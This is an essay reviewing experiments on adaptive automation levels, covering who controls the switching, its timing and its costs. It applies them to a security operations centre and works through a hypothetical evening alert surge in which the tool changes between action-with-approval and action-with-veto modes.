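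Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, propose an adaptive system for submarines, where one technician would watch for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to run the combat system. The tool would handle more alerts alone when the crew was busy, which it would infer from the submarine's instruments. Three manoeuvres in an hour, or more than 15 tracked contacts such as nearby ships, would count as a high workload. The idea is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and they call its central claim a "hypothesis rather than a result".

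The rest of the evidence comes mostly from simulated vehicles, aircraft and control tasks. As in a SOC, one person has to watch several things at once, but the sessions usually last minutes rather than a whole shift, and nobody is trying to manipulate the system.

### Switching on a timer

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, had people run a simulated control task while monitoring a second display. Automation helped with the main task 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level, and people did the task by hand the rest of the time. Comparison sessions used either no automation or full automation. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

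The level of automation mattered most for performance on the main task and for situation awareness. Low-level automation, in which the person makes the decisions and the computer carries them out, gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness, but this didn't improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time that automation was on mattered most for workload and for the second task, which people monitored better when that share was larger.

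Kaber and Endsley take the results as support for both intermediate levels and adaptive automation. The support for adaptive automation is weak, because the system switched on a schedule regardless of how busy anyone was. The dissertation also reports that automation worked best when it was on 100% of the time, with no switching back to manual work. The level that was best overall was not the best when automation was always on, so a SOC couldn't safely choose a level from one study and a switching schedule from another.

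### An aid that came on at the wrong times

*Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012) reports an experiment at the University of Central Florida that linked the level of automation to task difficulty. Sixty students drove a simulated robot vehicle through a town, looked for armed enemies in its video feed, and reported changes to the icons on a map. The map task alternated between easy and hard. One group had an aid that beeped whenever the map changed, and the other had an aid that drove the vehicle. Every student used both a version of the aid that was always on and an adaptive version that switched on and off.

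| Aid and measure | Always on | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Beep: map changes correctly identified | 59.7% | 50.3% |
| Driving: map changes correctly identified | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Beep: heart rate variability, compared with rest | −2.1 | +3.3 |
| Driving: heart rate variability, compared with rest | +17.5 | +11.2 |

Heart rate variability usually falls as mental workload rises. By this measure, adapting the beep lowered workload, but it also lowered performance on the map. Adapting the driving aid raised workload and lowered performance. All four differences were statistically significant. With both aids, however, students were slightly better at telling enemies from harmless people when the aid was adaptive. Their sensitivity rose from 0.922 to 0.938, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

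The timing explains much of this. Taylor built in a three-minute delay to imitate a system that needs time to detect a change in workload, but the easy and hard periods lasted only six minutes (or three at the start and end). The aid was therefore off for half of the hard time and on for half of the easy time, so it was no more likely to be on when students needed it. In effect, the adaptive version gave students the same aid for half as long. As one would expect, people missed more map changes when half the beeps were gone, or worked harder when they had to drive half the way themselves.

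A delay in changing the level matters less when conditions last longer. If conditions change every P minutes and the system reacts d minutes late, the level is wrong for about d ÷ P of the time, as long as d is shorter than P. In Taylor's experiment that was 3 ÷ 6, or half. With the same delay, the level would be wrong for only 2.5% of a two-hour surge of alerts. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about adapting to brief bursts, but it provides little evidence about adapting to a busy evening.

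The lower workload with the adaptive beep may not be an improvement either. Students who had the beep reported more effort and time pressure than those with the driving aid, probably because each beep signalled a change they had to deal with. When it was off, they may have felt less pressure because they didn't know they were missing changes. A SOC could reduce its analysts' workload in the same way by turning off a detector.

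### Results that favour adapting

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and found that adaptive or adaptable automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. This means the average person with changing automation performed better than about 64% of the people without it. The gains were largest when the person's state, such as high workload, triggered the change in automation, and smallest when a drop in performance triggered it.

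These figures are weak evidence that changing the level works better than fixing it. The comparison groups included people working by hand as well as people with fixed automation, so some of the gain may come from having automation at all. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't separate the two comparisons. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be a strange coincidence if different studies measured each outcome. Johnson also writes that intermediate levels improved performance in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but Kaber and Endsley reported no such improvement.

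*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) compared an aid that responded to workload with no aid. With the aid, people spent less time at high workload, but no less time overloaded, and their average workload didn't fall. This was partly because they used the help to do tasks they had previously skipped. The same could happen in a SOC, where analysts with a shorter queue might investigate alerts they would otherwise have ignored. A workload questionnaire would then show no improvement even though the SOC was catching more.

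In Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people sharing a workspace with an AI agent preferred autonomy that changed with the situation over fixed levels. So a changing level doesn't necessarily annoy people. But an agent working beside one person can adapt to that person's situation, whereas a SOC tool often serves a whole shift. A surge of email alerts may overwhelm the analyst who handles email while her colleague has nothing to do, and a single setting would suit only one of them.

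A system can also lower its level of automation to keep people involved. Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Collabor-Action!*, cite earlier work in which a robot could improve people's situation awareness by deliberately acting less autonomous than it was. The equivalent in a SOC would be a tool that could act alone but asks for approval on a quiet night to keep analysts in practice.

### Who should hold the switch?

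When the system detects a surge, it can change the level itself or suggest the change and wait for a person to accept it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), a thesis at North Carolina State University, compared the two. Forty beginners directed simulated air traffic while watching a gauge, and the system used their performance on the gauge to judge how busy they were. A control group had no help, and everyone else had help with one stage of the task, such as gathering information or making decisions. The computer suggested when to automate in one session and decided in the other.

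During automated periods, people directed traffic significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation. Clamann had expected the extra work of considering suggestions to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no sign of this. The result covers only the periods when automation was on, so it leaves out how well people coped by hand after turning down a suggestion. This could matter if they accepted suggestions mainly when these suited them.

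In a newer study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulation with four simultaneous tasks: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. When the estimated workload crossed a threshold, the system either took over a task by force or lit a switch to suggest that the aviator hand it over. When workload was low, it returned tasks in the same two ways. The aviators could not overrule forced changes.

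Each aviator also worked with and without a panel that explained the system's decisions. The table averages the results over both displays.

| Measure | System forces the change | Aviator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Noticing current details (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 61.6 | 60.8 |
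| Reported trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Score on the radio task (0 to 100) | 44 | 69 |

Only the differences in understanding, noticing details and radio scores were statistically significant. Letting the aviators decide therefore improved their understanding a great deal without measurably adding to their workload, though they noticed slightly fewer details. Some of the questions about understanding were about which tasks the system had recently automated, and people naturally remember a switch they pressed themselves. Remembering this is still useful in a SOC, where analysts can mistake their own tool's actions for an attack.

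The radio scores are harder to interpret. The automation was designed to score about 80% on that task, so aviators may have done better simply because they left the radio to the automation for longer.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary switching also improves trust, but they infer this from where the aviators looked. The aviators spent more time watching the fuel task when the system took it over without their choosing than when they handed it over themselves. Looking away from an automated task shows reliance rather than trust, and it isn't obviously wise when the automation gets about a fifth of the work wrong.

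The paper also recommends hiding the system's reasoning during demanding work, on the grounds that the explanatory panel increased workload. The reported averages seem to contradict this. With the panel visible, the aviators were better at multitasking (0.80 against 0.63), responding to the lights and anticipating what came next, although their understanding was somewhat worse. The paper reverses the signs of several scores so that higher always means more workload, and its recommendation seems to be based on a misreading of the result. I wouldn't use it as a reason to hide from analysts why a tool has changed its level of automation.

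Johnson cites similar evidence on adaptable automation, where the person changes the level unprompted. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, people under high stress who controlled the level themselves worked more actively and felt more confident. Automation that intervened when performance fell sometimes made people more tired and anxious. But in one of these experiments, neither arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task.

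None of these comparisons included a fixed level of automation, so they show how to change the level but not whether changing it works better than fixing it. They also rest on the assumption that an analyst is available to respond. A suggestion to raise the level is useless if the only analyst on duty is away from the desk, and Vogl and colleagues accept that emergencies may require a forced change.

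### What a change of level costs

Switching levels of automation takes effort, even when the new level is better. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people doing several simulated tasks at once. Workload stayed higher for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Switching levels in response to high workload therefore adds work when people have the least time for it.

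Rowan also discusses how people struggle to tell which mode the system is in. Someone who misses a change of level keeps acting as the old level required. The consequences are worst when the system switches between action with approval and action with veto, because doing nothing blocks the action at the first level but allows it at the second. An unpleasant surprise early on might also make analysts distrust the tool long after its settings have improved.

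Frequent switching makes both problems worse. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, studied a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The fastest rate produces 19 changes in a five-minute session. Those changes came at regular intervals, but a queue that hovers around a threshold would trigger them unpredictably.

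The trigger for changing the level can also be based on a wrong estimate of how busy people are, or on the wrong measure altogether. Conklin and colleagues separate the crew's workload from the submarine's exposure to attack. A crew evading a torpedo with no outside connection is extremely busy but hard to hack, so their tool would hold back minor alerts. During a routine communications session, when the crew is less busy but the submarine is exposed, it would show the technician more alerts. They also warn that attackers may influence the volume of alerts, although their design uses that volume to estimate workload.

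Even a well-timed change of level can leave people with an unpleasant job. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against automating at every feasible opportunity, and against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors while holding them responsible for the outcome. An analyst whose tool switches to action with veto during a surge is in that position, because she has less time to check each action but may still have to explain why the tool took a payroll server offline.

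### A surge on the evening shift

Suppose three analysts work the evening shift. While fewer than 200 alerts are waiting, their tool needs approval to isolate a computer (action with approval). At 200 or more, it isolates the computer unless someone cancels within 30 seconds (action with veto). Four alerts arrive every minute. The team closes three a minute under action with approval and five under action with veto, because it no longer has to answer every request. At 19:00, 170 alerts are waiting, so the queue reaches 200 at 19:30.

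The first problem with changing the level is that it can surprise analysts. For example, at 19:29 the tool requests approval to isolate the payroll server, which it can't do without a yes. An analyst thinks the activity is a scheduled backup and leaves the request unanswered while she phones the server's owner. At 19:30 the level changes so that the tool will act unless someone refuses, and a small notice appears on a screen she isn't looking at. Thirty seconds later the tool isolates the server. Her two colleagues see it go offline and start investigating it as an attack.

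By 19:31 the queue has fallen to 199, so the tool returns to action with approval. At 19:32 the queue reaches 200 again and the tool's level goes back up. Left alone, the tool would change its level every minute until the surge ended.

Suppose the team loses one minute of work at each change, because everyone has to check which requests now need an answer. Raising the level loses five alerts' worth of work, and lowering it again loses three. The team handles two more alerts a minute at the higher level, so it has to stay there for more than four minutes to make up for the eight lost. Switching every minute is therefore worse than staying at either level.

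The SOC could stop the oscillation by returning to action with approval only when the queue falls to 150. The higher level would then last about 50 minutes, ignoring the small loss at each change, and gain roughly 92 alerts after subtracting those lost to switching. However, the tool would act without approval while the queue is between 150 and 200, a range in which the SOC originally wanted people to decide.

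The increase in level may also have been unnecessary. If 60 of the 200 alerts came from one faulty detection rule, an analyst could close those 60 together in a minute, so the workload would be closer to 141 alerts than to the 200 the tool counted.

With the wider gap, the level falls back at about 20:20. A few minutes later, the tool reports probable ransomware on a laptop and asks to isolate it. An analyst reads the request, agrees with it, and moves on to the next alert without clicking anything. For the past 50 minutes, the tool would have isolated the laptop without a click. Now the laptop stays connected, and nobody phones to complain as they did about the payroll server.

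At 22:00 only 90 alerts are waiting, but the ransomware has spread and all three analysts are working on it, busier than at any other time that evening. Because the queue is short, the tool stays at the "action with approval" level, and its requests to isolate the next infected computers wait until an analyst stops to approve them.
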